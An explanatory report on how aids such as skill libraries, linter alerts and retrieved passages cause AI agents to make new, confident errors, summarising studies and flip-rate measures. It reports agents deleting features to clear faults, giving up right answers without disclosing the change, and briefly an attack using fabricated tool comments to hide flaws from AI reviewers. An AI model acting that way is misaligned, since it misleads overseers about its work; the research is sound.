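# How Annotations and Other Aids Create New Confident Errors in AI Agents

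## What counts as a new confident error

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over several steps, using software tools or a robot body. Most current agents run on large language models, which read text (and often images) and produce text, including the commands that operate a tool. Developers usually add aids to an agent's input, meaning anything that is there to help it judge or act. For example, they may number the buttons on a screenshot, attach passages from a search, paste in warnings from a program that scans code for faults, or supply a written procedure for that kind of task.

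An aid can raise an agent's average score, which is the usual reason for using it, and still make the agent fail tasks it would have solved alone. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compared agents' results on the same tasks with and without libraries of "skills", which are reusable written instructions for a type of task. With one library, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.2% to 82.1% on 392 spreadsheet tasks. It solved 66 tasks that it had failed without the library, but failed 19 that it had previously solved. All eighteen combinations of model, benchmark and library produced at least one such loss, with 553 gains and 324 losses in total.

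Some of those losses are not real. The spreadsheet grader could not evaluate certain correct formulas, and some changes are presumably due to chance because each task was run only once. But the pattern also held on a second benchmark, with 122 gains and 81 losses. Its questions about US Treasury documents have numerical answers that are easy to grade.

### Counting the flips

A negative flip is a task the agent gets right without the aid and wrong with it. A positive flip goes the other way. The terms come from Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, who studied what happens when a developer replaces an image classifier with a newer version. Their negative flip rate is simple:

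negative flip rate = (items right before and wrong after) ÷ (all items)

Two copies of the same network, differing only in their random starting values, both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, yet they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each copy is right on half of those images, swapping one for the other would cause new errors on about 5.2% of all the images without changing the average score.

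With an aid, the model stays the same and its input changes, but the bookkeeping carries over. Take an invented set of 1,000 tasks:

| | Right with the aid | Wrong with the aid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the aid | 650 | 50 (negative flips) | 700 |
| Wrong without the aid | 130 (positive flips) | 170 | 300 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. This 8-point gain is the positive flip rate (13%) minus the negative flip rate (5%), but other pairs of rates give the same gain. An aid with 80 positive flips and no negative ones would produce it. So would an aid with 280 positive flips and 200 negative ones, which makes the agent fail more than a quarter of the tasks it could already do. Both aids would show the same two accuracy percentages. In the table, 50 of the 220 remaining failures (nearly 23%) would not have occurred without the aid.

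Studies divide the number of flips by different totals. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, use only the cases the model originally got right. On the invented tasks, that gives 50 out of 700, or 7.1%, while Yan and colleagues' formula, which divides by all tasks, gives 5%. Both rates are reasonable, but they aren't directly comparable. Dividing by all tasks shows how many new errors to expect across a workload, while dividing by earlier successes shows how likely the model is to lose a correct answer.

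A flip also has to occur in the final answer or action to matter here. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts flips in retrievers, the search components that fetch passages for a model to read. A flip there is a query where a new retriever misses relevant material that the old one found. One new retriever had 143 such queries, but only 24 of them went from a right answer to a wrong one. The model was already answering the other 119 incorrectly, so the number of lost passages is a poor measure of how many answers got worse. Even flips in the final answer or action can be noise in a single pair of runs, so more careful studies repeat the runs and test for significance.

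### Confidence, stated and acted on

A confident error is a wrong answer or action that the agent gives with high stated confidence, or carries out without any sign of doubt.

The more familiar way for an agent to express confidence is a number, such as saying it is 90% sure. Its calibration is how closely these numbers match how often it is right. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents review finished code changes and estimate the chance that each one solved its task. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the true rate was 35%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77%, and the true rate was 22%. Across all models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. The experiment did not compare runs with and without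 an aid, so it shows the agents' overconfidence but not whether an aid would worsen or correct it.

A person might review every answer on which the agent's stated confidence is below 70%. If the agent's mean confidence on the 50 negative flips is 40%, most of them will be reviewed, and the aid has added an hour of work. If the mean is 90%, most of them will be accepted without review.

An evaluator can't tell which of these is happening from the agent's overall confidence. Suppose mean confidence is 82% on the 780 right answers, 56% on the 170 old failures and 90% on the 50 new ones. The overall mean is then 78%, the same as the accuracy, so an evaluator who compared only those two figures would call the agent well calibrated, even though it was most confident on its new mistakes. It also helps to measure confidence on the same 50 tasks without the aid. This shows whether the agent became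 more confident as its answers went from right to wrong, for example from 60% on a right answer to 90% on a wrong one.

Existing studies tend to supply only one part of this measurement. Tank and Nama, and Restrepo and colleagues, counted flips but did not measure confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured mean confidence on wrong answers, with and without tools, but only for questions that the model got wrong in every setting. Those questions correspond to the 170 in the table, so the measurement excludes the 50.

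An agent can also show confidence by acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or saying that information is missing. It uses 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should refuse or query. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In a typical failure, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook. The agent cancels, finds that no suitable seat exists, and only then reports a problem. Although its closing message expresses doubt, the study does not count this as abstention because the agent has already taken the critical step.

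*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also measures behaviour. Agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well agents detected wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. In the remaining wrong-value trials, about four in ten, the agent used the value in its next steps, sometimes explaining away what the conversation had established earlier.

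Many studies record only a model's stated confidence or only its behaviour, and a result for one may not hold for the other. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) provides some evidence that the two are linked. It reports that a model's stated confidence follows its readiness to commit to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. If so, high stated confidence partly repeats what the model's behaviour already showed, and is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

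### Wrong, irrelevant, ill-suited or misread

Both false and true aids can cause a negative flip. A true aid can do so if it is irrelevant, if it conflicts with the task, or if the agent misreads it.

The clearest case of a new confident error comes from an aid that is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) asked models to audit C and C++ functions for security flaws and attached notes in the style of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely stated that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often because they looked for the check and found it. A wrong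 aid is therefore much less dangerous when it gives the model a reason to look at the code than when it seems to make looking unnecessary.

True but irrelevant material can also do harm by leading a model to abstain from questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true, off-topic passages with each question. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it was right 83.7% of the time without passages. Such lost answers are negative flips, but not confident errors. The instructions also matter, because the model was told to answer only from the passages, and the runs without passages necessarily used different wording.

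Irrelevant text can also produce a firm wrong answer. One of Tank and Nama's questions was about the moving average of a customs-duty rate. Without skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 37.708%. With any of three skill libraries available, it answered 38.757%, though it never opened a skill. Its input included the skills' short descriptions but not their contents, and two of the descriptions contained the words "revised" and "customs". One changed answer could be chance, but chance is less likely when the same wrong figure appears with all three libraries.

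Guidance that conflicts with the task is harder to spot because it looks right. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 125 cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill but passed it with no skill or with a different skill on the same subject. Few of the harmful skills were obviously off topic. In 86 cases the agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out, and in another 24 it put its output in the wrong place. Advice about where to put files can be sound for most projects but cause an agent to fail a task that needs them somewhere else.

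Last, the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate and relevant aid. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) examines models that judge whether a research idea is new. Giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4 real retrieved papers turned 22 of its correct verdicts into incorrect ones. The study also looks closely at a sample of ideas that the model judged correctly all three times without the papers and incorrectly all three times with them. In this sample, the model wrongly rejected ideas in two ways. If one paper shared the idea's main framing, the model dismissed everything else in the idea as a small extension. In other cases, it matched each component to a different paper and called the whole a synthesis, even where human reviewers had explicitly described the combination as novel.

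Some real cases fit more than one category. Another of Tank and Nama's questions asked for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946. Without skills, an agent running the model MiniMax-M2.7 read 549 and 407 (in millions of dollars) and correctly answered 142. With skills, it followed a general procedure for navigating documents, read 949 for 1934, and correctly subtracted 407 to get 542. This error could be classed as a conflict with the task or as a misreading, but the paired runs show that they diverged when the agent read the source. Tank and Nama placed 59 of the 81 losses on that benchmark at this step.

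### Acting on a wrong aid, and missing what it leaves out

Researchers who study people working with automated equipment distinguish commission errors, in which a person acts on an aid that is wrong, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. Both fall under automation bias, people's tendency to accept automated advice over contrary evidence.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both in 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Every scenario contained one medicine that was dangerous for the patient. With no alerts, the students missed it in 49.1% of scenarios. With a faulty alert system that failed to flag it, they missed it in 77.8%. The faulty system also raised a false alert about a safe medicine, and the students left that medicine out in 64.3% of scenarios, compared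 with 7.4% with no alerts.

The comparison without alerts is essential for omission errors, because a student who misses a dangerous drug when the system raises no warning might well have missed it anyway. Students working without alerts missed it about half the time. However, each faulty scenario combined the missing alert with the false one, so the false alert may have drawn attention away from the real danger.

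For AI agents, the evidence on commission errors is easier to find. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) had agents answer yes-or-no questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding and asked again. They counted only cases where the agent had been right at first. Agents that gave up a right answer almost never mentioned the conflict. One agent described normally curved diaphragms, then received a false claim attributed to a radiologist and reported that the same curve was gone. Anyone who read only the second explanation would see a confident reading of the image and no sign that the agent had changed its answer. The study used 20 images, so its rates are rough.

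Fewer studies directly test omission in the strict sense among agents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a related case in which a search tool returns nothing and the model replaces a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information". This abstention is milder than treating the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Whether an error is one of commission or omission depends on how the model came to make it, not on what the final mistake looks like. Liu and Gao's models overlooked real flaws, which sounds like omission, but it was commission because they had first accepted a false statement that a check existed. If the analyser had produced no note and the model had taken its absence as a sign of safety, overlooking the same flaw would have been an omission error.

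Liu and Gao, like many experimenters, wrote their false notes on purpose to find out what happens when a tool makes an honest mistake. This report covers aids supplied in good faith, not text that an attacker plants to deceive the agent. But both can mislead an agent because it trusts what it reads. In one attack that Liu and Gao discuss, fabricated tool reports in code comments hide flaws from AI reviewers by claiming that the code is safe. Attackers have reason to make that claim, because Liu and Gao found that models are least likely to check assurances of safety.

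## A security linter that makes models break working servers

Liu and Gao had models judge existing code. Developers can also run a static analyser while a model is writing, so that the model corrects a fault before it finishes the program.

A static analyser (a linter, in its simpler forms) checks source code against a list of rules. Each rule describes a pattern, such as a call to a function that attackers often abuse, and includes a message for the programmer. When code matches a pattern, the analyser reports an alert with the line and the rule. Matching patterns is fast and takes little compute, but the analyser has no access to the description of what the program is for, so it reports the same alert whether the line is a mistake or something the program requires.

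One such rule concerns web servers written with Flask, a Python library. A Flask server set to listen on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from the same machine. If the programmer sets it to 0.0.0.0 instead, it listens on every address the machine has, so other computers can connect. The rule, from Semgrep, an analyser that supports many programming languages, matches the second setting and warns that it "could expose the server publicly". The rule file labels its confidence as high for every program. Datadog's *listen all interfaces* rule flags the same line for the same reason. Both warnings are accurate, but many servers are meant to accept connections from other machines.

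### From alert to rewritten line

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested what happens when a model receives such alerts as it writes. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on three sets of Python tasks:

- SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, with one set of tests for whether a program works and another for whether it is secure. Analysers rarely flag the solutions.
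- BaxBench has 84 web-server tasks. The researchers start each server in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine, then test it from outside and attack it with real exploits.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, all chosen because an analyser flagged a model's solution. A language model, GPT-5.1, judges whether each program works and whether it is secure.

The Steering method runs Semgrep on the unfinished program after each line the model completes. Suppose the model is writing a Flask server. When it writes the line with 0.0.0.0, the rule matches. The surrounding software then stops the model, deletes that line and everything after it, and adds the alert to the end of the user's message. With the alert come a recommendation for that rule, which GPT-5.2 wrote before the experiment, and an instruction to follow it only if it does not conflict with the task. The model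 then continues from the last remaining line. If it triggers the same alert again, the software deletes the whole program and the model starts over. After at most five rollbacks, the model finishes with Semgrep switched off.

A program succeeds if it both works and is secure. These are the success rates without alerts and with Steering, in per cent:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
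|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 9.3 → 6.4 | 12.9 → 14.0 | 31.4 → 34.8 |
| BaxBench | 4.8 → 3.6 | 10.3 → 10.3 | 38.9 → 28.6 |
| RiskyPy | 31.5 → 28.8 | 34.7 → 30.6 | 52.5 → 64.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, DeepSeek's gain on RiskyPy and its loss on BaxBench.

### The unreachable server

The BaxBench loss comes mostly from the 0.0.0.0 rule. The task specification requires the 0.0.0.0 setting because the tests connect from outside the container. In 83 cases the rule interrupted a model whose program had worked without alerts. The models removed the setting in 79 of them, although the prompt told them to put the task first. Two of the three models never kept it. Lunghi and colleagues call this overcompliance, meaning that a model follows an aid even where it contradicts the task. Human developers tend to respond to false alarms in the opposite way, by ignoring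 the analyser, which leaves their code intact.

The fault is easy to miss because a server on the loopback address starts normally and answers requests from the same machine. A developer who tries it on a laptop sees a working program, and the analyser gives no further warnings. The server fails only when it is deployed in a container or a data centre and other machines try to connect. The researchers did not ask the models how sure they were, so this is a confident error only in the sense that the models replaced a correct line and delivered a finished program.

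Some of the study's security figures improved with Steering. The share of DeepSeek's servers that the analyser flagged fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and this may explain part of the drop in exploits, because an exploit can't succeed against a server it can't reach.

The study also sorts outcomes by rule, and it labels only 38 cases for this rule "Broke", far fewer than the 79 removals. This is because the researchers first assign "Did nothing" to any program that the rule still flags or whose original version was already secure, and only then check whether the program stopped working. So a server that worked, resisted every attack and then became unreachable counts as "Did nothing". At least 41 of the 79 removals must have that label, because no other label fits a program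 that originally worked, and no case for this rule ended in a working server that the rule no longer flagged.

The "Broke" label leaves out many of the failures in DeepSeek's results. Over three runs of the 84 tasks, DeepSeek produced 166 working servers without alerts and about 121 with them, a net loss of 45. Yet it has only 32 "Broke" labels across all rules and all three benchmarks. The number of its programs that were both working and secure fell from about 98 to 72, which means at least 26 negative flips in 252 attempts. None of these flips is labeled "Broke", because the label applies only to programs that were insecure to begin with.

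DeepSeek-V4.1-flash disputed 75% of the false alarms from Liu and Gao. It could refute those by finding the supposedly missing check in the code. But the alert about 0.0.0.0 is true, and nothing in the code contradicts it. To reject that alert, the model has to weigh it against a requirement elsewhere in its instructions.

How the alert is delivered also seems to matter. Lunghi and colleagues tried putting the analyser's message into the code as a comment, without a recommendation. DeepSeek then produced flagged servers about as often as it did with no alerts, and its success rate on BaxBench stayed at 38.9%. Its success rate on RiskyPy fell from 52.5% to 45.7%, though that change was not significant. The two methods differ in both the position and the content of the alert, so it isn't clear which difference kept the servers working.

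Repeated steering may also lead a model to give up a correct decision. A model that writes 0.0.0.0 a second time loses its whole program and has to start again, so it must make the same right choice several times in a row. Many RiskyPy tasks also call for requests to web addresses that are worked out while the program runs. A rule flags these requests, but DeepSeek still kept them in 53.4% of cases. Perhaps removing the request would too obviously defeat the program's purpose, while a program with a changed server address still looks finished, but the study does not test this.

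### Easy repairs and hard ones

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs judged secure from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Overall success still rose by 11.9 points. Much of that gain does not require an analyser. With Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own program without outside help, DeepSeek's overall success reached 63.5%, almost the same as with Steering. The clearest advantage of the alerts was that they required less output text. Steering used 1.7 times as much as writing the program once, while Self-Refine used 18.3 times as much.

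The effect also depends on what it takes to satisfy a rule. For each rule, Lunghi and colleagues subtracted the share of cases that Steering broke from the share that it solved. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with the number of cases in brackets:

| What the rule flags | Usual repair | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | Swap in a safer parser | −6.1 (33) | +3.0 (99) | +28.3 (99) |
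| `eval`, which runs text as code | Restructure the program | −31.6 (19) | −33.3 (63) | +63.6 (33) |
| `pickle`, a risky way to load stored data | Restructure the program | −50.0 (6) | −21.4 (14) | +41.7 (12) |
| System commands run through a shell | Restructure the program | −27.8 (18) | −4.2 (48) | −2.2 (45) |
| A server on 0.0.0.0 | None, the task requires it | −25.9 (27) | −15.9 (82) | −23.1 (78) |

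Swapping the XML parser is a local, mechanical change. But if a calculator program uses `eval` to evaluate the user's input, removing it means writing new code to interpret arithmetic. The Qwen models often deleted the flagged call and then failed to build a working program around the replacement.

The researchers conclude that rules with a local repair benefit most. The XML rule supports this in that it is the only one with a positive result on more than one model. But Qwen2.5-72B's +3.0 comes from nine programs solved and six broken, and DeepSeek's largest gains came from two rules that require restructuring. A safer conclusion is that weak models should not receive alerts that require restructuring. It is also hard to say what makes a model strong enough to handle them. The larger Qwen model did little better than the smaller one despite having five times as many parameters, and DeepSeek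 differs from both in developer and age as well as size.

All these differences may be too favourable, because they also leave out secure programs that stopped working. They are biased in the other direction too, because a program that breaks counts against every rule that interrupted it, even if only one repair caused the failure.

### When the analyser grades its own advice

Lunghi and colleagues tested four analyser-guided methods on three models using RiskyPy, and compared each of the 12 combinations with unguided code generation. All 12 significantly increased the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts, by between 12.3 and 48.4 points. Only two, both with DeepSeek, significantly increased the share that worked and that the GPT-5.1 judge classified as secure.

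Two experienced engineers reviewed 50 programs. The judge agreed with one on 74% of them and with the other on 72%, while the engineers agreed with each other on only 66%. The judge's errors could hide some real gains, but missed gains are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the success rate according to the judge fell in seven of the ten other comparisons.

Part of the explanation is that analysers miss most weaknesses. On SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, and the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those. The analysers also raise many false alarms. On RiskyPy, the judge considered 39–52% of the flagged working programs secure, so a model that removes such an alert does not make the program safer.

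*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) found similar results when it compared static analysis with a test that used real attacks. The two disagreed on 36.8% of 28,984 working programs. The analyser missed 40% of the programs that the attacks compromised and flagged 27% of those that resisted them. The choice of test also changed which method of helping the model looked best. Human reviewers disagree with analysers about as often. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), Semgrep matched the human verdict on 65% of samples and CodeQL, a more elaborate analyser, on 61%.

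A program can also pass a security linter because it no longer does its job. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that existing techniques achieved their security gains mainly by removing the vulnerable code or producing irrelevant output. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), analysers rated 64.8–98.5% of programs as secure, but only 3.0–13.3% were both secure and working.

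In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) saw both effects when they asked two small models to repair whatever the Python analyser Bandit reported. The share of programs without Bandit alerts rose from 9.9% to 52.5% for one model and from 5.0% to 59.4% for the other, while the share that worked roughly halved. A second analyser, Semgrep, also showed the security gain, but it is not a fully independent check. The later study by Lunghi and colleagues points out that the two analysers share rules for the most common patterns, so a repair that clears an alert in one will often clear it in the other.

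The same problem affects more positive results. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) cut the share of GPT-4o's programs with security issues from over 40% to about 13%, but they used Bandit both to supply the feedback and to measure the result. The share of working programs also rose by about 10 points. This is encouraging, but unlike a loop that supplies only alerts, theirs also showed the model which functional tests had failed and rejected any revision that broke a passing program.

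### Would a full coding agent do the same?

Lunghi and colleagues studied small and medium models that wrote one Python file at a time and could not run their programs or look around a project. A coding agent could start the server in a container, find that it did not respond and restore the setting. The evidence also covers few rules, because only 11 of the 225 in the set ever interrupted a model, and only six did so often enough to analyse.

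Stronger agents can make good use of accurate alerts. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested the coding agent Claude Code on 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, each with at least one planted violation of the project's rules. When an external checker reported where each violation was and what a repair should achieve, the share of runs ending in a repair that compiled and kept the new feature rose from 26% to 69% with Claude Haiku 4.5, from 46% to 90% with Sonnet 5.5 and from 45% to 93% with Fable 5.1. Wynter's company sells the checker, but the scoring did not rely on it.

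The experiment shows that capable agents will sometimes delete a feature to get rid of a fault. The checker normally warns the agent if it deletes a file that the proposed change had added. With that warning switched off, deletions rose from 7 to 19, from 2 to 29 and from 0 to 17 of 125 runs for the three models. The checker's findings didn't cause this behavior, since agents given no findings deleted the new feature in 13, 31 and 44 runs. The findings were about real, planted faults, so the experiment doesn't show how the same agents would handle an alert that contradicts the task.

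### Keeping false alarms from doing damage

The simplest remedy is to filter out alerts that conflict with the task before the model receives them. A team that deploys its servers in containers can switch off the 0.0.0.0 rule for those projects. Catching less predictable conflicts requires comparing each alert with the specification, which another model would probably do.

Results from Liu and Gao suggest that a separate check works better than an extra instruction, though neither is dependable. They first reworded a tool's false assurances as claims to verify. Accuracy on vulnerable functions rose from 64% to 82% in the first sample, but only from 38% to 45% in a new one, an increase that was not significant. They then used a separate model call to check each claim against the code, and listed the refuted claims for the auditing model. In a fresh test, this raised one model's accuracy from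 54% to 66%. A second model gained half as much, which was not significant.

Using the same kind of call to discard alarms would be risky. When Liu and Gao had a model check true concerns about the code, it rejected 45% of them. A filter with that error rate would protect some working servers but let many real faults through.

Lunghi and colleagues also suggest making the model either fix each alert or justify the flagged line by pointing to the specification. They have not tested this, but Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) built a similar system in *CodeCureAgent*. Their agent investigates a warning and decides whether it is a false alarm. It then repairs the code or suppresses the warning, and the system builds the project, reruns the analyser and runs the project's tests. One of their examples shows why the agent has to decide first. An analyser reported that a Java field was unused, and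 the rule's documentation advised deleting it. But the Lombok library generates code that uses the field, so deleting it would have broken the program.

On 1,000 warnings from Java projects, the agent classified 30.4% as false alarms. The researchers inspected 291 of its classifications and found 91.8% correct, which is promising for mature projects with test suites. The final tests would catch an unreachable server only if they connected from another machine, because a test run inside the server's container would still pass.

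*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach and gives the final decision to program analysis. The model writes a small program that sets up the conditions around the suspicious code. Automatic checks reject this program if it rules out inputs that could really occur or skips part of the reported path. A more precise analyser then works out whether the error can happen, and the system discards the warning only if it can't.

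The test covered 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were real bugs. With GPT-5.5, the system discarded 102 of the 160 false alarms and no real bugs. Systems that let GPT-5.5 decide discarded 123 to 127 false alarms, but also 11 to 18 real bugs. Even when GPT-5.5 was given the precise analyser's results, letting it make the final decision discarded four real bugs and no additional false alarms.

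The analysis takes about ten minutes per warning, so it is too slow to run after every line of code. It also determines only whether the reported error can occur. For the 0.0.0.0 rule it always can, because the server does accept outside connections. Whether the server should accept them depends on the task and the deployment plan, which an analyser that reads only the code cannot take into account.

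## Retrieved passages that do not contain the answer

Like code analysers, search components work by matching. They find text that resembles a question, which may not be text that answers it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a language model information that its training did not cover, such as a company's internal documents or last week's news. Developers split the documents into short passages and index them. For each question, a retriever scores the passages by shared words, similarity of meaning, or both. The software adds the top few passages to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them and from what it learned in training. In the simplest systems, the retriever returns its top few passages every time, even if none of them contains the answer.

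### Relevant but not sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage about mistyped web addresses is highly relevant but insufficient. A passage that names CERN as the laboratory is sufficient, and under the definition it would be sufficient even if the claim were false.

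The test needs no answer key, so a system can apply it to live questions, but it requires close reading. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient with the added detail that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

The researchers labelled 115 questions by hand according to whether the passages supplied with each were sufficient to answer it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, and they used it to label three standard question sets. The passages were sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, which pairs questions whose answers change over time with hand-picked web pages. They were sufficient for about 44% of the questions in Musique and HotPotQA, which often require combining several facts.

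### Fewer admissions of ignorance

The main experiments used four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller, open-weight Gemma 2 27B. Passages raised the share of right answers overall, but the models abstained less. Joren and colleagues report that abstention fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini. They suggest that having any context may make a model more confident, though they did not test this.

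Gemini's fall is the most striking of the three and the hardest to interpret. The 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model without passages has good reason to abstain because the answers may have changed since its training. With passages, it should abstain much less. A model that abstained only when the context was insufficient would go from 100% to 22.6%, close to Gemini's 18.6%.

The study does not say which questions the 18.6% covers. It reports how often Gemini was right on FreshQA with sufficient and with insufficient context. If 18.6% is the abstention rate for the whole set, those figures imply that only about 3% of answers were wrong and that the fall in abstentions came almost entirely from more correct answers. If it is the rate for the questions with insufficient context, Gemini was wrong on about 40% of them.

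Claude's 52% abstention rate supports the second reading. Claude answered about 64% of all FreshQA questions correctly, so it can have abstained on at most 36% of them, and its results on the other two sets also rule out 52%. The 52% therefore probably covers only part of a set, unless it came from a different prompt. So the "before" and "after" figures may describe different questions. A comparison by Rashtchian and Juan has the same problem. Gemma's wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context, but the second percentage excludes all the questions for which retrieval had worked.

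A cleaner comparison is available for two small models, which answered the same questions with and without passages. The published prompts for these runs allow "I don't know" in both conditions. The figures are percentages of all questions, without passages and then with them:

| | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 2.8 → 19.6 | 76.4 → 53.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotPotQA | 18.8 → 36.8 | 57.0 → 40.4 | 24.2 → 22.8 |
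| Mistral 7B, Musique | 6.6 → 28.8 | 29.8 → 11.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B, HotPotQA | 32.0 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.2 | 60.4 → 44.2 |

Abstention fell in three rows out of four, but wrong answers rose in only one, so new right answers must have offset most of the lost abstentions. These are net figures, and could still include many negative flips and changes from "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

There is stronger evidence that models answer when they shouldn't than that retrieved passages cause them to do so. On the 52 hand-labelled cases with insufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong answer 40.4% of the time, Claude 36.5% and GPT-4o 15.4%. The prompts may be part of the cause, because those the study lists for answering from search results restrict the model to those results but don't include an option to decline.

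### Withholding an answer after the model has written it

The simplest remedy, withholding every answer that rests on insufficient context, would also discard many correct answers. The leading models were right on 35–62% of such questions, sometimes because they already knew the answer and sometimes because an incomplete passage supplied the one fact they were missing.

Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer was right. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong:

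risk of error = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency))

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the fitting procedure chooses a, b and c. The system withholds an answer if the risk is above a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the system gives fewer answers but a larger share of them are right, so a hospital could choose a stricter threshold than a trivia app.

On HotPotQA, adding the sufficiency label to a filter that used only the model's confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct. The gain was over 10 percentage points for Gemma at the strictest thresholds, and over 5 points for Gemini when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on Musique, the label didn't help, and the fitted value of c was zero. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, so filtering by confidence alone already caught most of the errors that a filter could catch. The method lets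 a developer reduce confident errors without retraining the model, though it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### When the instruction forbids the model to use its memory

*In RAG We Trust?*, the study in which a model abstained in all 147 runs with irrelevant passages, found that accuracy fell even when a retriever had chosen the passages for the question. The model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, was right in 83.7% of runs without passages and 77.6% with the retrieved ones. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them.

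The six-point gap is nine runs out of 147, and those 147 runs covered only 37 distinct questions. Most of the questions were about famous people and places that the model already knew, so retrieval could add little. It would presumably help more with facts outside the model's training.

The prompt explains most of this behaviour. It told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. A model that follows these instructions has to abstain when the passages are irrelevant, even if it remembers the answer. The model was allowed to use its own knowledge only in the runs without passages, and the study did not test irrelevant passages with a prompt that allowed this.

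*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) varied only the instruction. Each of the 30 test cases paired a three-part question with reference material that usually covered only some of the parts. In one case, the material stated that a visa applicant must pay the UK's health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not whether healthcare is then free. With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made claims about 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. When one added sentence told them to answer only from the material and to say which parts it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

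Those claims were unsupported but not necessarily false, so the 71% and 90% are not error rates. With the added sentence, Llama also left 7% of the covered parts unanswered, up from 1%. Both models still tended to overstate what they had read. For example, one turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "No". A stronger judge model found an unsupported addition of this kind in 17% of Claude's covered parts and 19% of Llama's, even with the instruction.

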